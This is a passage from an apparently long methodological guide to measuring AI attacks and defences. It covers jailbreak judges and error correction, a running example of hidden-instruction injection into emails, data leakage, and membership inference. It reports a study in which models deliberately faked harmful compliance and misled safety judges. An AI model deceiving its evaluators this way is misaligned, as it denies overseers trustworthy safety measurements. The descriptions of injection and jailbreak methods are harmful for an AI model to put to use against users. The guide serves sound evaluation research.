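If the judge misreads the results, the measured success rate will be wrong even when the attack is strong and the control is fair. A judge can miss real successes or count failures as successes, and it may make either error more often for one system than for another.

### Five kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that searches the response for fixed phrases. For jailbreaks, it usually looks for refusals such as "I can't help with that" and counts every other response as a success, including nonsense and evasive answers. It also misses successful attacks in which the model apologises and then complies. *TRAP* (2026), which describes an automated jailbreak method, reports that its keyword judge did not check whether the response met the attacker's goal and was more permissive than judges with written scoring criteria.

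Researchers can instead train a classifier on responses that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier is fast and consistent, but it may rely on superficial features of the text. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports that one such classifier, from the SORRY-Bench test, was reasonably reliable overall but may have given too much weight to the end of a response.

A general-purpose language model can also judge responses using written criteria. It can assess responses that no list of phrases covers, but its verdicts depend on the criteria and on how researchers convert a rating into a yes or no. *TRAP* describes three published judges that use GPT-4 to rate responses and count only the highest rating as a success. These judges give an unreadable rating the lowest score, so a formatting error by the judge is counted as a failed attack.

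Human judges can apply the intended definition most directly, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, and those without specialist knowledge can't tell whether technical instructions would work. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) reports that some researchers have four experts score each response and accept it as a jailbreak outright if all four call it harmful. If each expert independently recognised 90% of real successes, all four would recognise only about 66% of them.

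For an assistant that uses tools, a program can inspect the final state of the system. In the email experiment, it would look for a sent message to the attacker containing the invoice. This leaves little room for interpretation, but the program finds only the harms its developers anticipated, so it would miss an assistant that pasted the bank details into an ordinary reply. A simpler check is whether the model's output contains a set phrase. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, they followed StruQ's developers in testing whether they could make the model print a phrase such as "Hacked". If the matching is loose, a model that quoted the phrase in a warning to the user might also count as hijacked.

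The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a fixed rule, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. In another experiment, a jailbreak's success rate was zero on every model under a phrase-matching judge, but as high as 43% on GPT models under a different judge.

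### How judge errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's reliability. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. Real successes contribute TPR × (true rate) to the measured rate, and real failures contribute FPR × (1 − true rate), so

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

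Chouldechova and colleagues use this relation to compare two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from either system, but on average it reports a success rate of 0.46 for one (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) and 0.60 for the other (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30). Because overall accuracy does not show this difference in error rates, they ask researchers to report a judge's performance separately for each model and each jailbreak.

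In one reported case, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe response as harmful. Such errors were rare with other models.

### Correcting the email results

Researchers who know both rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. To estimate the two rates, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored.

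Suppose the email researchers do this and find that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. The table also includes a case where the filter changes the log format, so the judge catches only 45% of successes when the filter is on.

| Condition | Measured rate | TPR | FPR | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 43.2% |
| Filter, judge equally reliable | 4% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
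| Filter, judge misses more | 4% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 4.7% |

The first two corrections go in opposite directions. With these error rates, the judge's missed successes outnumber its false alarms when the true success rate is above about 17%, and the reverse is true below that.

The company's slogan is still roughly true, since the filter stops 95% of injections if the judge is equally reliable and 89% if it isn't. But unequal reliability would invalidate a comparison between two good filters. If both had a measured success rate of 4%, but the judge caught 90% of successful injections against one and 45% against the other, the second filter would let through twice as many.

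The labelled sample adds uncertainty of its own. In the notation used here, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give becomes

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁) / (TPR − FPR)

where r is the measured rate, t the corrected rate and n the number of tasks, and people have labelled n₀ real failures and n₁ real successes. If they label 100 of each, the standard error of the corrected 2.3% is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the uncorrected 4%. Almost all the uncertainty from labelling comes from the FPR. When attacks rarely succeed, researchers therefore learn more by labelling additional failures than additional successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each first and using the results to divide the remaining effort.

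### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is close to zero for a judge that does little better than guessing. Small errors in the estimated rates then produce large errors in the result. The result can also be negative if the measured rate is below the judge's FPR, such as a measured rate of 4% with an FPR of 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction with an FPR of 3.2%, set the result to zero whenever the measured rate fell below that value. A zero set this way doesn't show that every attack failed.

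A measured rate of zero is hard to interpret when the judge has a low TPR, but it can still limit how high the true rate could be if researchers know the TPR accurately. With a TPR of 20% and no false positives, zero detected successes in 200 attempts would put the upper limit at about 7.4%, compared with 1.5% for a perfect judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault in agents that handle transactions, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. That is too pessimistic for a judge whose TPR is known accurately, but the paper's figure of one fifth was only a rough guide to the share of individual faults that its judge caught.

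The most serious problem for a comparison is that researchers may measure the judge's error rates on one system and apply them to another. Lee and colleagues show that their correction works on new data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is really a success. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when this assumption fails. Two judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, TPR − FPR for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with the other's. One comparison that used shared error rates confidently favoured the wrong model. In a simulation where TPR − FPR was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected.

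An alternative uses labels from each system separately:

corrected rate = rate in the labelled sample, according to people + λ × (judge's rate on all tasks − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

where λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. Fiedler found this method more stable when the judge was weak. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased if the labelled sample differs from the test data. Researchers can avoid both problems by drawing the labelled runs at random from each condition. In the email experiment, people should therefore check runs with the filter on as well as off, preferably without knowing which is which.

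### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

Even a perfect judge can't make an experiment valid if its test prompts don't represent harm. To compare 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of the prompts succeeded. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% or more.

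Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that answering many of them would not violate the policies under any reasonable interpretation. These included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model behaves properly when it answers such requests, which helps explain why success rates were high even without a jailbreak.

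They checked the ten prompts on political activities one by one against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly allowed. Several prompts only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden. When asked about campaign materials for different groups, Llama 3 requested more details and treated the campaign as a marketing campaign. It refused the only prompt whose answer would clearly have broken the policy.

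Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and contrasted it with OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. The review makes that contrast unconvincing, although we can't infer from ten prompts what share of all 160 were faulty. Prompts like these can also distort comparisons of defences, because a model that refuses more harmless questions will appear safer.

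The 200 injection tasks need the same scrutiny. Obeying a hidden instruction to mark a message as important may be undesirable, but it does far less damage than obeying one to forward an invoice. Researchers should decide which outcomes count as harm before they see the results.

### Judges and the outputs that attacks produce

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary refusals and harmful answers, but attacks can produce stranger text. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak made of meaningless characters may cause more incoherent or invented answers, which common judges sometimes count as successes. Huang and colleagues found that their judge had accepted responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text, so they filtered those responses out.

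*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on responses produced under attack. It ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, selected the responses that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these and rated 5,205 (78%) harmless. In a check of 90 labelling assignments, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 95% of the time on whether responses were harmful.

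The researchers then took a set of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from the largest Gemma model tested. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful didn't solve the problem. For one judge, the chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

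These results describe mostly difficult cases because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. This selection left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. It also left out any real successes that StrongREJECT had missed, so the study can't show how often judges underestimate attacks.

Other studies report much better agreement. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses drawn at random from 32,491. They agreed with each other on 93.4% and with three language-model judges on 88.5% to 97.1%. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students labelled 279 attacked conversations and settled disagreements by discussion. The study's three judges had F1 scores of 86%, 66% and 62%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged conversations that broke the rules with the share of rule-breaking conversations that the judge flagged.

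Differences in sampling probably explain part of the gap between these studies. A random sample can contain many obvious refusals, and if 90% of attacks fail, a judge that labels every attack a failure agrees with people 90% of the time. Agreement on totals is even weaker evidence that a judge is accurate. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labeled 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe, so they could have disagreed on as few as 14 responses or as many as 286.

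### Attacks that exploit the judge

The more attempts an attacker makes, the more chances the judge has to report a success wrongly. Suppose no injection gets past the email filter, but the judge wrongly reports a success in 2% of runs. If the researchers try each message ten times and count it as successful when the judge reports at least one success, the measured success rate will be about 18%, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

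*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false positives from the judge inflated the reported success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that varies the characters in a request and may try up to 10,000 versions. On one model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. This adjustment can only lower a success rate, because it ignores successes that the judge missed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

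Some attacks use the judge's score to guide the search. This rewards any text that raises the score, including text that exploits a flaw in the judge. The same study followed several attacks as they ran and found no consistent rise in how harmful people judged the responses to be. Nasr and colleagues also warn that automated judges can be exploited in this way.

Using one judge for the search and another for the final score helps only if the two make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges often made the same mistakes. On responses that every other judge got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell from over 50% to between 17% and 30% in the reported comparisons. Near-unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong too, so a majority vote cannot replace human labels.

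### Whether a jailbroken answer is useful

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give the attacker nothing useful. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could call malicious code harmful even if it wouldn't run. That is a reasonable test of willingness to help, but it doesn't measure how much the answer would help an attacker.

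Some models give deliberately useless answers to harmful requests. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) asked more than 80 models to write responses that sounded harmful but contained deliberate errors. More capable models were better at this, and answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro misled all eight judges tested. Some models also chose this strategy when given a choice between refusing, complying and faking compliance. Classifiers trained on a model's internal signals could detect the deception, but outside testers often can't see those signals.

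*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers. To avoid verifying dangerous instructions, it trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and marked their answers. The jailbreaks often made the answers less accurate.

This loss may be shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, and reported the best result from ten ways of asking each set. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Developers therefore can't assume that a jailbreak will make a capable model much less useful.

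The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the set that required the most and 12.0% on the set that required the least. Multiple-choice questions may also understate the loss on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment with some of the jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without the usual refusals lost an average of 40% on a task that required it to act over several steps.

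## Leaked data, misleading cues and groups that differ from the start

Even with a strong attack and an accurate judge, the data can produce a false result. The filter's developers may have trained it on the test messages. The attack messages may share a feature unrelated to attacks, such as their layout. Or the researchers may compare two groups that differed before the experiment began.

### Test, temporal and selective leakage

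Researchers normally divide their data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which represents the data the model will process later. Data leakage occurs when researchers train or tune a model using information that would not be available in real use. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls this data snooping and distinguishes three types.

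Test leakage occurs when developers use the test set before the final evaluation, whether by training on it or by choosing the model's settings based on test results. Leakage can be subtler in text classifiers that weight each word by how rare it is in a collection. If developers calculate the weights before they separate out the test documents, those documents influence the model.

Temporal leakage occurs when researchers ignore the order of events, for example by training a detector on this year's malware and testing it on last year's. Old public datasets cause a milder form, because researchers who know what worked on them build that knowledge into new methods.

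Selective leakage occurs when researchers remove examples using information that a working system would not have. For example, they may drop every malicious app that only a few virus scanners recognise, which leaves the obvious cases, or keep only the apps that their analysis tool can process.

Suppose a share ℓ of the 200 injection messages was in the email filter's training data. Then

measured success rate = ℓ × (rate on leaked messages) + (1 − ℓ) × (rate on new messages)

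If half of the messages leaked and the filter stops all of those, a measured success rate of 4% means that 8% of new messages succeed. Researchers who know which messages leaked can report results for leaked and new messages separately.

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of the crudest kind of leak, in which test data is included in the training data. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for program code, by training it further to recognise functions with security flaws. They used three public collections of functions and kept a fifth of each for testing. Then they trained other versions with 20% to 100% of the test functions added to the training data. Leaking 20% raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the size of the leak. The larger training set can't explain much of the gain at 20%, because adding a fifth of the test functions made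 it only about 7% bigger.

These versions were trained on the leaked functions ten times, so a model whose original training included them only once would probably gain less from the leak.

### Why undisclosed training data is a problem

Researchers who fine-tune a commercial model can keep their training and test sets apart and still have a leak, because the developer may have trained the original model on the test data. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-4's training data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources", which could easily include a public test set.

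Evertz and colleagues looked for such leaks in seven models, four of them commercial. They used PrimeVul, one of their three collections, which draws on well-known open-source projects. They gave each model the first half of 100 functions and 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately. Safety training might have suppressed memorised text, so they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 complete messages, but it still could not reproduce the missing text. They also searched the web archives listed in the GPT-3 paper and found no pages from the projects.

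They concluded that leakage was unlikely in this case but couldn't rule it out. A model may also benefit from a text that it can't recite, and the reconstruction test would miss that.

The safest test data is data that first appeared after the model's training cut-off, the date when its developers stopped collecting text. If a test set spans that date, researchers can compare results on the older and newer examples. A model that does much better on the older examples may have been trained on them, although the newer ones may also be harder.

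### Harmless apps from one shop and malware from another

A model can score well on unseen data by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with the task. Arp and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. For example, if most attacks in a dataset came from one part of a network, a detector may learn to flag addresses in that part instead of recognising attacks.

AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 11 million Android apps, draws on 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese app markets. An app picked at random has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores where apps come from will therefore collect harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

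To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina, to the first and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. At least ten virus scanners had flagged each malicious app. They trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset, using features from two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. This simple classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

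| Detector | Source of malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese markets | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
| Opseqs | Chinese markets | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

Recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged apps that were malicious. Out of every 1,000 malicious apps, Drebin missed 36 when the malware came from Chinese markets and 154 when it came from Google Play. Accuracy barely changed because ten in every eleven apps were harmless, so a program that labeled every app harmless would have an accuracy of 0.909.

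The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that best identified harmless apps, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise apps from Google Play.

The malware changed along with the cue, but a greater difficulty in recognising malicious apps on Google Play is unlikely to be the main reason for the result. When Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless and malicious apps from one market at a time, recall was 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina, both lower than the 0.846 for Google Play. So malware from the Chinese markets was easy to catch only when the harmless apps came from somewhere else.

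### Simple baselines and explanation methods

Researchers can often find misleading cues by training a much simpler model on the same data. Arp and colleagues did this for VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects vulnerabilities in program code. Its dataset has 39,757 code snippets, 26% of which are labelled "vulnerable". They trained a linear support vector machine whose only input was which sequences of three neighbouring tokens (words, numbers or symbols) occur in a snippet.

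When both models wrongly flagged 2.9% of the safe snippets, the linear model detected 96.3% of the vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker detected 81.8%. The linear model was also 18 times smaller. It ignores almost all of the code's order, so its success suggests that doing well on this dataset doesn't require following a program's logic.

To see what the network relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's answer and scores how much each token contributed to it. They listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for every snippet in the training data. Brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers appeared most often, although brackets and commas are common in both safe and vulnerable code.

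The vulnerabilities studied here arise when a program writes more data into a buffer, a reserved block of memory, than the buffer can hold. The dataset did contain accidental cues. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers with a size of 32 were in snippets labelled safe. Arp and colleagues conclude that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of such artefacts. However, its preparation step replaces numbers with placeholders, so the network could hardly have read the sizes. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the network combined short fragments instead of following the code. Replacing the numbers also hides whether the data fit into the buffer, so a model could label some snippets correctly only by chance or from accidental cues.

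A baseline can be simpler still. Kitsune is a detector of network attacks that calculates 115 features for each packet of data and feeds them to a set of neural networks. Its developers had tested it on 119 minutes of traffic from a small network, during which the malicious program Mirai began to spread. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. The rule raises an alarm when the count falls outside the range

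Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of the counts in normal traffic are below Q₁ and a quarter are above Q₃. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%. This doesn't prove that Kitsune is useless against other attacks. But the attack in this recording was so conspicuous that the test couldn't justify a complicated detector.

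Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a misleading cue can remove the cue and test again. Some programs try to identify who wrote a piece of code from its style, and researchers have tested them on entries to a programming contest. Arp and colleagues noticed that many contestants pasted their own template into every entry, including parts they never used. When they deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. Part of that fall could have come from the mismatch between training and test files, so they also deleted the unused code from the training files and retrained the methods. Accuracy was then only 6% and 7% lower than at the start. The methods had relied heavily on the unused code, but once retrained they could identify most authors without it.

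Another check uses pairs of examples that differ only in the relevant respect. Evertz and colleagues cite research in which language models scored highly on vulnerability-detection tests but couldn't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

None of these methods shows which cues are legitimate. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation can be a valid signal for one purpose and spurious for another, so researchers need to define the purpose beforehand. A company that wants to block one current attack campaign may reasonably use the sender's network address, but it couldn't then claim that its detector recognises attacks in general.

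### Membership inference without the model

In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training set. People use it to look for private data or copyrighted works, and to check whether a test set has leaked. Texts from the training set are called members and all others non-members.

Most attacks start from the model's loss on a text. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × sum over tokens of log p(token | preceding tokens)

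Training lowers a model's loss on members (the texts in its training data), so an attacker guesses that texts with a low loss are members. But simple or common texts have a low loss even when they are not members. More advanced attacks therefore compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text, or use only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

To measure how well an attack works, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in the model's training data. They can train a small model on a random part of a collection and use the rest as non-members. Few can afford to do this with a large language model, so many researchers assembled the two groups after the model was trained. Their members were older texts of a kind that developers usually train on, and their non-members were texts published after the model's training. WikiMIA, a widely used dataset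 of this kind, contains Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and events after the start of 2023.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate such groups without using the model. For WikiMIA, they extracted the dates from each text and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. This rule found 52.3% of the members while wrongly including 5% of the non-members. The best published model-based attack found 43.2% at the same false-positive rate. A classifier based on which words occurred in each text found 94.7%.

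They beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined, though sometimes narrowly. Four of them illustrate how the groups differed:

| Dataset | Difference between the groups | False alarms allowed | Members found by best published attack | Members found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Dates of events | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (old books) | Format of the preface added online | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
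| LAION-MI (image captions) | Translation of non-members into English | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, one month apart | Changing topics | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The creators of some of these datasets tried to make the groups alike. For the Gutenberg dataset, they chose only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the members went online before February 2019 and the non-members later, and in between the site changed details such as the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html".

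Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK*. Meeus had helped create the Gutenberg dataset. When the team cut the first and last tenth of every book to remove the added text, a classifier that never used the model still had an AUC of 0.89. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The books that went online later contained fewer offensive words, among other differences.

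Despite these results, the attacks may still detect membership to some degree. An attack might use both the date of a text and a real trace of training, and these datasets can't separate the two. Requiring an attack to beat a blind classifier helps only a little. On WikiMIA, the blind classifier is almost perfect, so an attack has almost no room to do better. On other datasets, an attack that beats a simple blind classifier might be using differences that a better blind classifier could also find.

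### How random assignment repairs the comparison

For each text, let s₁ be the score that the attack would give if the model had trained on it, and s₀ the score if it had not. Researchers can observe only one of these with a single model. The difference between the groups is

average score of members − average score of non-members = average of (s₁ − s₀) over members + (average s₀ of members − average s₀ of non-members)

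The first term on the right is the effect of training. The second is the difference that would exist even if the model had trained on none of the texts. In WikiMIA, this difference includes at least six years of changes in dates and vocabulary. If researchers choose the members at random, the second term is zero on average. Random assignment also balances differences that nobody has thought of, which matching by publication year can't do.

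Some developers have published random splits of their data. The Pile, a large open collection of text, has an official test set that the developers of the Pythia models left out of training. Meeus and colleagues found that a blind classifier did no better than guessing on most parts of this collection. They then tried 11 attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using six kinds of text from a lightly filtered version of the split, and got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.54.

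*CheckMIABench* (2026) takes its groups from a single training run. It tests Pythia models after 97,000 training steps, before they finish their first pass over the data, and compares texts used before that point with texts scheduled for later. Blind classifiers found no difference between the two groups, and no attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

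*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for such results. Models may retain little of each text because they train on huge collections and often see each text only once. Non-members may also share text with members. Among the Wikipedia articles in the Pile, about a third of the seven-token sequences in non-members also occur in members, and the share can reach 77% for program code.

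Removing the overlapping non-members can undo the random assignment. Meeus and colleagues examined a version of the Pile split from which the strictest filter had removed every non-member with more than 20% overlap. The AUC of their blind classifier rose from 0.51 to 0.86 for program code and from 0.48 to 0.78 for medical papers. The non-members that remained were unusual texts, so the groups differed again.

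### A coin flip inside a real training run

When attacks fail on randomly split data, training may have left no trace, or the attacks may have failed to detect it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace directly. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which had published the model's data and training procedure. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of its training and replaced 0.135% of the tokens with chosen documents.

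The documents came in 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how well the model already predicted them. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document went into the training data. The institute's own run served as the control, because it used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements. If L is the average log-probability per token, each document's gain is

τ(d) = L with the insertions − L in the control run

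and the estimated effect of membership is the average, over all pairs, of the inserted document's gain minus its partner's.

For 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, the effect of one insertion was 0.0221, meaning that training once on a document raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average. Scientific papers that were never inserted also gained 0.0421, almost twice the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for scientific papers, probably because the other inserted papers had made all scientific writing more predictable. Without the held-out document in each pair, researchers could have mistaken this general shift for evidence of membership.

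The trace was real but too small to identify single documents reliably. An attack that compared the two runs had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Adjusting the scores token by token raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each source raised it further, to 31.4%. No real attacker would have the exact control run, and attacks that used only the finished model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5.

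Combining evidence from many documents makes it easier to detect that a model trained on a collection. With the control run, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test required 14 pairs with a similar model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published model from before this training stage. Banaei and colleagues planned only the basic comparison of the two runs in advance, so the collection test and the adjusted scores need confirmation. They also placed every document at the start of a block of training text, which probably made detection easier.

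### What random assignment costs

Researchers have to assign the texts before training begins, so they normally need control over the training. Some membership studies on image classifiers trained up to 100 models on different data, which is impractical for large language models. Banaei and colleagues needed to train only one further model, but they depended on a developer that had published its data order, random seeds and intermediate model. They also searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data to check that the new documents were not already in it.

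Researchers can reduce the compute required, usually with some loss of external validity. Fine-tuning on random members takes little compute, but the results may not apply to the original training. Other researchers insert artificial texts, which overlap little with the rest of the data and can be repeated as often as needed. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on such texts in CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The best attack had an AUC of 0.70 on texts that appeared 1,000 times, and the same attack had an AUC of 0.54 on texts that appeared ten times. Strange, heavily repeated texts are easier to detect than ordinary ones, so these results are close to the worst case. *Hubble* (2025) provides open models with controlled insertions, so other researchers do not have to train their own.

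If nobody assigned the texts at random, researchers can compare texts from just before and just after the training cut-off. Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers from February and March 2023, and their blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.534. But texts only a month apart can still differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month.

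The problem is most serious for someone who wants to prove that a company trained a model on their work, because they need to know how often the attack would wrongly indicate this for a model that wasn't. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without a proper sample of such cases, nobody can evaluate how well any attack works in practice, no matter how much attacks improve. The collection test in OLMo doesn't remove this difficulty, because it also needs comparable documents that the developer left out of training.

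Random assignment is much easier for the email filter. If the researchers write the attack messages themselves and take the harmless ones from employees' inboxes, the filter may only learn to recognise the researchers' style. Instead, they could collect 400 ordinary messages, insert a hidden instruction into a randomly chosen half, and insert a harmless sentence of similar length into each of the others. A classifier given only the date, sender and length of each message should then do no better than guessing. The test would lose some realism, because a criminal would probably write the whole message around the instruction.

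## Whether results carry over to other attacks, datasets and models

Suppose the researchers have ruled out every internal fault and know that the email filter lowered the attacks' success rate on their 200 messages with one assistant. The company now wants to say that the filter "generalises", which covers three claims: the filter stops new kinds of attack, works on other people's mail, and protects an assistant built on a different model. Each claim needs its own evidence because each depends on different things staying the same.

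| Claim | What has to stay the same | What to hold out of training and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks | New attacks share the features by which the filter recognises old ones | Every attack of one family, such as all messages that pose as a system notice |
| New data | Attacks differ from harmless text in the same way, and harmless text gets similar scores | A whole dataset, such as all the mail of one company |
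| New model | The other model reacts to the attacks and the defence in the same way | Every model of one family, such as all Llama models |

### Holding out whole groups

Researchers often divide their examples into training and test sets at random. Messages from the same source, or with the same template, then end up in both sets, and the test measures how well a detector recognises examples like those it was trained on. To test whether results carry over to other attacks, datasets or models, researchers have to hold out a whole group of examples. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), for example, trains detectors on two families of jailbreak and tests them on a third.

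In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes for detecting malicious prompts. Probes are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal signals as it processes a prompt. Fomin held out each dataset in turn from a collection of about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on held-out datasets. The chance that a harmless prompt scored higher than a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

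One possible reason is that the probe had learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, and a second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time from the same signals. But a 12.5-point gap also appeared on five datasets that contained both kinds, so one-sided datasets can't be the whole explanation. None of seven standard remedies improved the result by more than 0.7 points.

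A held-out dataset usually differs in both its attacks and its surrounding text, so a poor result could come from either. Researchers can find out which by placing the same attacks in different surroundings. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave harmlessly worded instructions to ProtectAI-v2, a publicly available injection detector, first alone and then inside ordinary documents. The detector's average estimate of the probability of an attack fell from 0.52 to 0.07. Since the instructions were the same, the surrounding text caused the drop. The extra length wasn't the reason, because the instructions scored 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding around them and 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text.

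### New kinds of attack

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. Most people who built defences had tested them only against small changes to pixels. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tried a wider range of attacks, including four new ones, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

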